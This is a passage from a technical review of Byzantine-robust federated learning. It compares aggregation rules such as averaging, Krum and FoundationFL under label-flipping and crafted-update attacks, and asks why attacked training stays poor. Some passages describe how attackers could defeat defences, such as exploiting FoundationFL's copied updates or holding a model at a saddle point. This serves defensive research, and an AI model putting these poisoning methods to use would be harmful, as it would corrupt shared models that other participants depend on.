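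The experiments used ten clients, one of which reversed its labels, so that a 0 became a 9 and a 1 became an 8. When each client had only one class, averaging gave the highest accuracy on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, although no rule matched the accuracy of training without an attack. When all clients had similar data, averaging was clearly worse than the robust rules for softmax regression on MNIST. Averaging was also more accurate than the robust rules on very different data when the tenth client flipped no labels, so part of its advantage there was unrelated to the attack.

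Peng and colleagues did not test Krum, but their results fit those of Yang and Imam, who found a case in which averaging still worked despite wrong labels but every version of Krum failed.

Averaging can have a larger advantage when there is no server and clients exchange models only with their neighbours in a network. *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that the error of weighted averaging then depends on the malicious share of the whole network, while the error of a robust rule depends on the malicious share of the worst neighbourhood. In one of the paper's networks, one client in ten is malicious, but some honest clients receive a third of their models from it. Since the squared error grows with the square of the share, this difference alone would make the squared error about 11 times larger for a robust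 rule than for averaging. In the experiments, averaging did best when clients held different classes, and robust rules did better when the clients' data were similar.

### Strengthening older rules instead of replacing them

Fang, Nabavirazavi and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?*, agree that simple rules can be enough, but assume a much stronger attacker who controls 20% of the clients and knows all their updates. Their method, FoundationFL, adds artificial updates before applying the coordinate-wise median or the trimmed mean:

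1. The server notes the highest and lowest value that any client sent for each parameter. These values form two extreme vectors.
2. It measures each update's distance to the nearer of the two vectors and selects the update for which this distance is greatest.
3. It adds copies of the selected update, half as many as there are clients.
4. It takes the median or trimmed mean of each parameter over the clients' updates and the copies.

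The copies make the updates more alike on average, which is meant to limit what an attacker can do. The table gives percentage error rates on MNIST when 20 of 100 clients are malicious.

| Rule | No attack | Wrong labels | Fang attack on Krum | Fang attack on trimmed mean | Min-Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 5 | 7 | 10 | 32 | 90 |
| Trimmed mean | 6 | 6 | 8 | 27 | 19 |
| Krum | 10 | 10 | 90 | 10 | 11 |
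| Selected update alone | 8 | 12 | 91 | 12 | 12 |
| FoundationFL with trimmed mean | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Krum's row partly supports the view that Krum's weakness matters less in practice. Its error hardly changed except under the attack designed for it, so an attacker who can only change labels, or who prepares for a different rule, may achieve little. But a server cannot assume that attackers don't know which rule it uses.

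In the fourth row, the server skips the last two steps and uses the selected update directly. FoundationFL then fails against the same attack that defeats Krum, although it selects the update differently. Its protection comes from combining many clients' values for each parameter.

That protection has a limit that the experiments did not test. An attacker who knows the rule and every client's update can work out the artificial updates, because they are copies of one of those updates. Fang and colleagues assume that attackers cannot see them because the server is secure. With 100 clients, the server adds 50 copies. If more than 25 malicious clients send the same update and the server selects it, their updates and the copies make up most of the 150 values for every parameter and control the median. In the tests, the error stayed at or below 12% with 45% of clients malicious, but none of the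 12 attacks was designed to exploit the copies. The two that the paper calls adaptive come from *A Little Is Enough*, which appeared years before the defence. The convergence proof does not rule out this attack either, because it assumes that the server generates the artificial updates from clean data.

The test that Fang and colleagues describe as running on a production system is a simulation with 1,000 clients, from which the server samples 300 per round. A fifth of the clients are malicious, 200 times the highest share that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic. The Min-Max attack raised the error of averaging to 75%, while the error of FoundationFL stayed at 5%. Sampling alone therefore does not protect averaging when many clients are malicious.

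### Where attackers may be stronger

Several attacks on Krum need only the data of the clients the attacker controls, and those in *XFED* do not require these clients to communicate with each other. Real attackers could therefore use them without seeing other people's updates. The objection about cost remains, because attackers still have to change the software on their devices, and the tests typically assumed that they controlled about 20% of the clients.

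Fake clients could make such a share affordable. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume in their estimates that the operator keeps fake clients out, and they say that a company with millions of fake accounts should improve its checks before it deploys federated learning. To reach 20%, an attacker has to add one fake client for every four real ones, which means 250 million for an app with a billion users but only 250 for a project with 1,000. Fang and colleagues tested MPAF, an attack designed for fake clients that pushes the model towards one the attacker has chosen. On MNIST, it raised the error to 90% with averaging and to 23% with the trimmed mean.

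With so many attackers, a random sample of clients can contain more malicious clients than honest ones. Li and colleagues had every client take part in every round to avoid this. If 20% of clients are malicious and the server draws ten at random, malicious clients outnumber honest ones in about 0.6% of rounds.

The argument that attackers are weak is also less persuasive for consortia of banks or hospitals. These have between 2 and 100 members, who all take part in every round. One dishonest hospital among ten is 10% of the clients and can attack in every round.

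Shejwalkar and colleagues simulated consortia of 50 members in which some of the members' customers supplied wrong labels. The wrong labels had almost no effect, even when updates were simply averaged. This held whether the malicious customers all belonged to a few members or were spread evenly among members. The researchers did not test crafted updates in consortia. They argue that members have contracts and professionally maintained software, and would risk criminal liability. These are good reasons to think outsiders would struggle to break in, but weaker reasons to trust every member, since a dishonest member already controls its own software.

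The paper's conclusions also apply only to attacks that reduce a model's overall accuracy. According to its appendix, clients with mislabelled data can plant a backdoor despite state-of-the-art defences, even though the same technique barely affects accuracy in an undefended system.

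## Does attacked training end in a poor local minimum?

El Mhamdi and colleagues argued in 2018 that Krum converges as proven, but to an ineffective model. The loss of a neural network has many points where training can stop, and in their view attackers steer training towards a bad one. Their experiments show that a short attack can do lasting harm, but they don't show that the model reached a local minimum. Later work leaves at least two other explanations open.

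### The attack that stopped after 50 rounds

The main evidence is a run on MNIST with 30 honest and 27 malicious clients. The network had one hidden layer of 100 units, and the initial learning rate was 1. The malicious clients used the single-coordinate attack for 50 rounds and then stopped. Krum's model remained ineffective for at least 950 more rounds, until the end of the run.

The medoid rule failed in the same way. Brute did not, but its test was again easier. When the rules measured distance by the infinity norm and the attackers shifted every parameter, training did not recover after the attack stopped under any of the three rules, including Brute.

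A shrinking learning rate cannot explain the lack of recovery. The rate was still about 0.91 after 1,000 rounds under the schedule El Mhamdi and colleagues give, so training steps were still nearly full-sized.

The size of those steps mattered in the runs with 9 malicious clients out of 39, where training with Krum failed at an initial learning rate of 1 but was only slower at 0.2. El Mhamdi and colleagues suggest that at a high rate, the attack pushes the model into a region that ordinary training rarely visits. This doesn't explain why the model stays there.

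### Three explanations

The 2018 paper's own explanation is that the attack moves the model into a region where the honest gradient is close to zero or always leads back to the same poor point, so honest training cannot move it out.

A steady bias could hold a model at a poor solution even if there is no local minimum there. Suppose a model has one parameter x, the honest gradient is hx, and attackers add a constant push of −b to the aggregate. Training settles at x = b/h, where the push cancels the honest gradient, although the best value is 0. The honest gradient there is b, so this is not a stationary point of the honest loss, and the model returns to 0 once the push ends. *A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum* (2025) gives a general bound of this kind, in which the error that remains after training grows with the aggregation error.

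The attack could also damage the network itself, by making some weights very large or by switching off hidden units. The hidden units in the 2018 network output zero whenever their input is negative. If an attack makes a unit's input negative for every image, the unit contributes nothing and receives no gradient, so training cannot reactivate it. If this happened to all 100 units, training could change only the 10 output biases, out of about 79,500 parameters. The model would then give the same answer for every image, with an accuracy of about 11% at best.

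By a rough calculation, the attack was large enough to cause such damage. With 27 malicious clients out of 57, Krum accepts a change of about 1,470 standard deviations in one parameter. Assuming that honest updates have a standard deviation of 0.001 per parameter, this change moves a weight by about 1.5 per round at a learning rate of 1. Weights in this network typically start at around 0.05. Fifty such changes in the same direction could move one weight by more than 70, and the honest gradients of the units connected to it would then become very large too.

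A large parameter does lasting harm only if the honest gradient does not repair it. If the attack raised one output bias by 70, the model would predict the same digit every time, but honest training would close the gap between that bias and the others by about 1 per round and undo the change in roughly 70 rounds. Weight decay, the small penalty on large weights that El Mhamdi and colleagues used, would not repair the damage that the honest gradient leaves. Over the last 950 rounds, it would shrink a weight that received no other gradient by less than a fifth.

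The explanations overlap when all of a network's hidden units are switched off. Such a network can literally be at a local minimum, since no small change to its parameters lowers the loss. This minimum differs from the usual picture of a valley because the loss around it is flat and reinitialising the units would repair the network.

### Why the learning rate matters

Sun, Li and colleagues (2021), in *FL-WBC*, derived a formula for how long an attack's effect lasts. Let δ be the difference between the attacked model and the model that the same training would have produced without an attack. With one training step per round and similar clients, honest training changes this difference in each round to approximately

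(I − ηH)δ,

where I is the identity matrix, η is the learning rate and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how the loss curves. Along a direction with curvature h, each round therefore multiplies the difference by 1 − ηh.

- If h = 0, the difference never shrinks.
- If ηh = 0.01, less than 0.01% of the difference remains after 950 rounds.
- If ηh is greater than 2, each step overshoots by more than the last and the difference grows.

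The third case may explain the contrast between the two learning rates. Large weights can greatly increase the curvature of the loss. At a rate of 1, training becomes unstable along any direction with curvature above 2, while at a rate of 0.2, the limit is 10. Damage that raised the curvature to 5 would therefore prevent recovery at the higher rate but not at the lower one.

A steady bias explains the contrast less well, because in the one-parameter example the model settles at b/h whatever the learning rate. Noise complicates this, and under the bound in *A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum*, the best learning rate is smaller when the aggregation error is larger. But the effect is gradual, since raising the malicious share from 30% to 40% raises the paper's error coefficient for Krum from 10.5 to 18, which lowers the best learning rate by at most about 24%.

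The table compares what the explanations predict.

| | Trap | Steady bias | Damaged parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error after the attack stops | Stays high | Falls | Stays high or falls slowly until someone resets the parameters |
| Honest gradient during the attack | Near zero once the model settles | About as long as the deviation that gets through | Zero for inactive units; possibly huge if weights are large |
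| Curvature at the end | No direction in which the loss curves downwards | No particular pattern | Flat for inactive units; steep if weights are large |
| Effect of a lower learning rate | Harder to push the model in, but also harder for it to leave | About the same end point, reached more slowly | Much less damage |

In the MNIST run, the failure continued after the bias ended at round 50, so by these predictions a steady bias cannot be the whole explanation. We cannot tell from this run whether the cause was a trap or damaged parameters, because El Mhamdi and colleagues reported accuracy on test images, which would stay low in either case.

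### Other runs in which the attack stopped or weakened

Milder attacks usually leave no lasting harm. In *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (2020), malicious clients trained on wrong labels for the first 75 rounds and then stopped. On both CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, the model soon recovered its ability to recognise the affected class. *Data Poisoning and Leakage Analysis in Federated Learning* (2024) reports the same recovery after 120 rounds of poisoned data on CIFAR-10. In both papers, poisoning was more effective late in training, when few clean rounds remain to correct it. These results are what we would expect from a steady bias, but wrong labels produce much smaller deviations than the single-coordinate attack.

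A crafted attack can also keep the error high for a long time without trapping the model in a poor local minimum. Before designing PoisonedFL, Xie, Fang and Gong ran the Fang attack on MNIST against the trimmed mean, with one fake client for every five genuine ones. The error stayed high for nearly 1,000 rounds and then fell, although the attack continued. In the early rounds, only about 10% of the coordinates in the malicious updates changed sign from one round to the next. Later, more than 40% did, so the updates increasingly cancelled each other out and the model became accurate.

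The same paper observes that moving a model far enough in a random direction ruins its accuracy. An attacker therefore only has to keep pushing the model in the same direction, without finding a poor minimum.

There is better evidence that an attack's effect lasts when the attack targets particular images. Sun and colleagues studied malicious clients that tried to make the model mislabel a few chosen images of clothing. The effect outlasted the attack. When the attack worked, Hδ was close to zero, so the change lay in directions where the honest loss was nearly flat. They had honest clients add random noise to parameters along which the loss hardly curved, which removed the effect within one round when clients had similar data and within five when they did not.

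That result does not directly apply to the 2018 run. A change along flat directions of the honest loss barely reduces ordinary accuracy, so it can persist unnoticed. A model that fails on everything must have moved in directions where the honest loss rises at some point during training.

More recent work on recovery gives mixed results:

- *Fast, Private, and Protected* (2025) found that training may not regain its accuracy after a severe attack, even after several rounds without one. The proposed server discards any model whose estimated loss rises too sharply and returns to the last approved version. Several rounds are too few, however, to tell slow recovery from none.
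- In *CoSIFL* (2025), the server used no defence for ten rounds against clients that reversed their updates, then switched one on. Multi-Krum recovered slowly and some other defences did not recover. If the attackers were still active, a defence that kept letting them through would look the same as a trap.
- Shaaban, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *When Clients Are Orchestrated*, restored a model on MNIST from about 9% accuracy to 90% by estimating clean updates from stored ones.
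- *Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery* (2026) achieved results comparable to retraining from scratch in far fewer rounds.

The two methods from 2026 show that a server can repair a poisoned model with few resources. Both intervene in the model instead of only continuing honest training, so their success does not show whether gradient descent would have escaped a poor local minimum by itself.

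When clients use momentum, the wait after an attack also has to be long enough for the old malicious updates to fade from their running averages. *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (2024) describes this as a "healing phase" after a malicious client turns honest. It lasts about 1/(1−β) rounds, or 100 rounds for β = 0.99. An attacker who controls only one client at a time can keep every client's average contaminated by changing which client is malicious three times in each such period. The resulting bias never stops, so training ends at a worse solution.

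### Making a saddle point look like a minimum

Attackers can also hold a model at a saddle point instead of a minimum. The gradient there is zero, but the loss falls in some directions, as the ground does on either side of a mountain pass. Ordinary gradient descent almost always leaves such points, because even a small displacement in a downhill direction grows with every step. *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) shows how attackers can prevent this.

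Suppose the aggregation rule guarantees only that its output lies within Δ of the true gradient. Near a saddle point, the true gradient is itself shorter than Δ, so attackers who can use the whole error can cancel it. One of the paper's examples has the loss

F(w₁, w₂) = ½w₁² − (λ/2)w₂²

near the origin. The loss rises along w₁ and falls along w₂. With exact gradients, each step multiplies w₂ by 1 + ηλ, and the model soon leaves. But the gradient along w₂ has length λ|w₂|. As long as |w₂| is at most Δ/λ, attackers can make the aggregate's second coordinate zero, and w₂ never changes. The model moves to w₁ = 0 and stops there, as if it had reached a minimum.

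The usual remedy for saddle points is to nudge the model at random. This fails if the nudge is too small, because any starting point within Δ/λ of the origin remains stuck. With a nudge drawn from a disc of radius 2Δ/λ, the formula in the paper gives a 61% chance of staying stuck. The chance that ten independent nudges all fail is less than 1%.

Yin and colleagues build their method, ByzantinePGD, on larger and repeated nudges:

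1. The server trains with a robust aggregation rule until the aggregate is no longer than 3Δ.
2. It moves the model to a random point within a chosen radius and continues training from there for a limited number of steps.
3. If the model travels far enough, the server concludes that it was at a saddle point and resumes normal training from the new position.
4. If the model stays nearby, the server tries again from the original point. After a set number of failures, it accepts that point as an approximate local minimum.

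The server judges whether it has escaped a saddle point by how far the parameters have moved, because malicious clients could also lie about the loss. If the server's gradients have error Δ, the theorem guarantees a point where the gradient has norm at most 4Δ and the remaining downward curvature is at most of order Δ^(2/5), for a fixed number of parameters. No method that sees only gradients with this error can guarantee a curvature limit better than order Δ^(1/2).

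We can conclude little about real networks from the guarantee in its present form. For a model with 80,000 parameters, its constants are so large that the limit on curvature already follows from the theorem's assumptions unless Δ is below about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵. Yin and colleagues did not try to optimise the constants. They analysed the median, the trimmed mean and a filtering method, and listed Krum among the rules that guarantee only a small gradient.

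*Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Allen-Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2020) gives a stronger guarantee for SafeguardSGD, a method in which the server adds up each client's gradients over a window of rounds and excludes clients whose totals drift too far from the majority's. A constant bias builds up faster than the random noise in honest gradients, so attackers cannot hold the model at a saddle point for long without being detected. The proof assumes that honest clients draw their data from the same distribution.

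The experiment used an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 with ten clients. Accuracy without attackers was 91.7%. SafeguardSGD was tested with four malicious clients, and Krum with three to stay within its limit on malicious clients.

| Attack | Krum | SafeguardSGD |
|---|---|---|
| Small shift (0.3 standard deviations) | 22.4 | 91.8 |
| Reversed gradient, scaled by 0.6 | 28.7 | 89.3 |
| Reversed gradient, full length | 70.9 | 92.1 |
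| Wrong labels | 83.5 | 92.4 |

These results support the use of memory, but they are final accuracies, so they don't show that SafeguardSGD reached a minimum or that Krum was stuck at a saddle point. Reaching a local minimum also doesn't ensure good accuracy.

A saddle-point attack might explain the MNIST run, even though such an attack works only while it continues, because the model can be slow to escape afterwards. Over 950 rounds, a small displacement grows more than 10,000-fold if ηλ is 0.01, but only 2.6-fold if ηλ is 0.001. With the smaller value, the model would still appear trapped when the experiment ended.

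### Measurements that would settle the question

Most papers on these attacks report only accuracy or loss, which can be equally bad in a poor local minimum, under a steady bias or in a damaged network. Researchers who simulate all the clients could measure much more, including the honest gradient and the curvature, but nobody appears to have published both for the end of an attacked Krum run.

Researchers could test this by averaging the gradient over all the honest clients' data at the final model. If the average is far from zero, the model is not at a local minimum. The short reversal should leave it far from zero. In the setting of Xie and colleagues, Krum selects an update of −0.1 times the honest mean until the gradient exceeds about three spreads, and then tends to select an honest one. The reversed updates raise the loss and the honest ones lower it, so the model should hover where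 the gradient is about three spreads long, if the loss is steep enough nearby.

A small gradient can occur at a saddle point or on a plateau as well as at a minimum. The smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian gives the curvature in the direction where the loss bends downwards most, so if it is clearly negative, the point is not a minimum. Researchers can estimate this eigenvalue without writing out the whole matrix, which would have 6.4 billion entries for a model with 80,000 parameters. The test by Sun and colleagues is the closest published measurement, but it concerned a different kind of attack and did not involve Krum.

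Researchers could test whether the model recovers by having the server average only honest updates after the attack. This removes the attackers and the extra noise that comes from Krum using a single update. Training could continue from two copies of the model, one unchanged and one with its largest weights and inactive units reset. If only the reset copy recovers, damaged parameters are the likely cause of the other copy's failure.

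**Learning rates.** *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L₀, L₁)-Smoothness* (2026) shows that learning rates can be compared systematically under attack. It tested 42 combinations of momentum and learning rate on MNIST, with three runs of each. Momentum of 0.9 or more consistently did better, and the best learning rate varied between settings. But the server used a form of geometric median, not Krum, and the paper compared accuracy. A similar test of Krum should also compare runs after the same total movement, since 500 rounds at a rate of 0.2 allow about as much movement as 100 rounds at a rate of 1. If the run with the lower rate still does better, the size of each step matters as well as the total movement.

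The change that Krum accepts in one parameter grows with √d, where d is the number of parameters in the model. If training fails because a single malicious update moves that parameter too far, a network with 100 times as many parameters and the same noise in each should fail at roughly a tenth of the learning rate. El Mhamdi and colleagues used networks of about 80,000 and one million parameters, but with different datasets and learning rates, so comparing their results cannot test this prediction.
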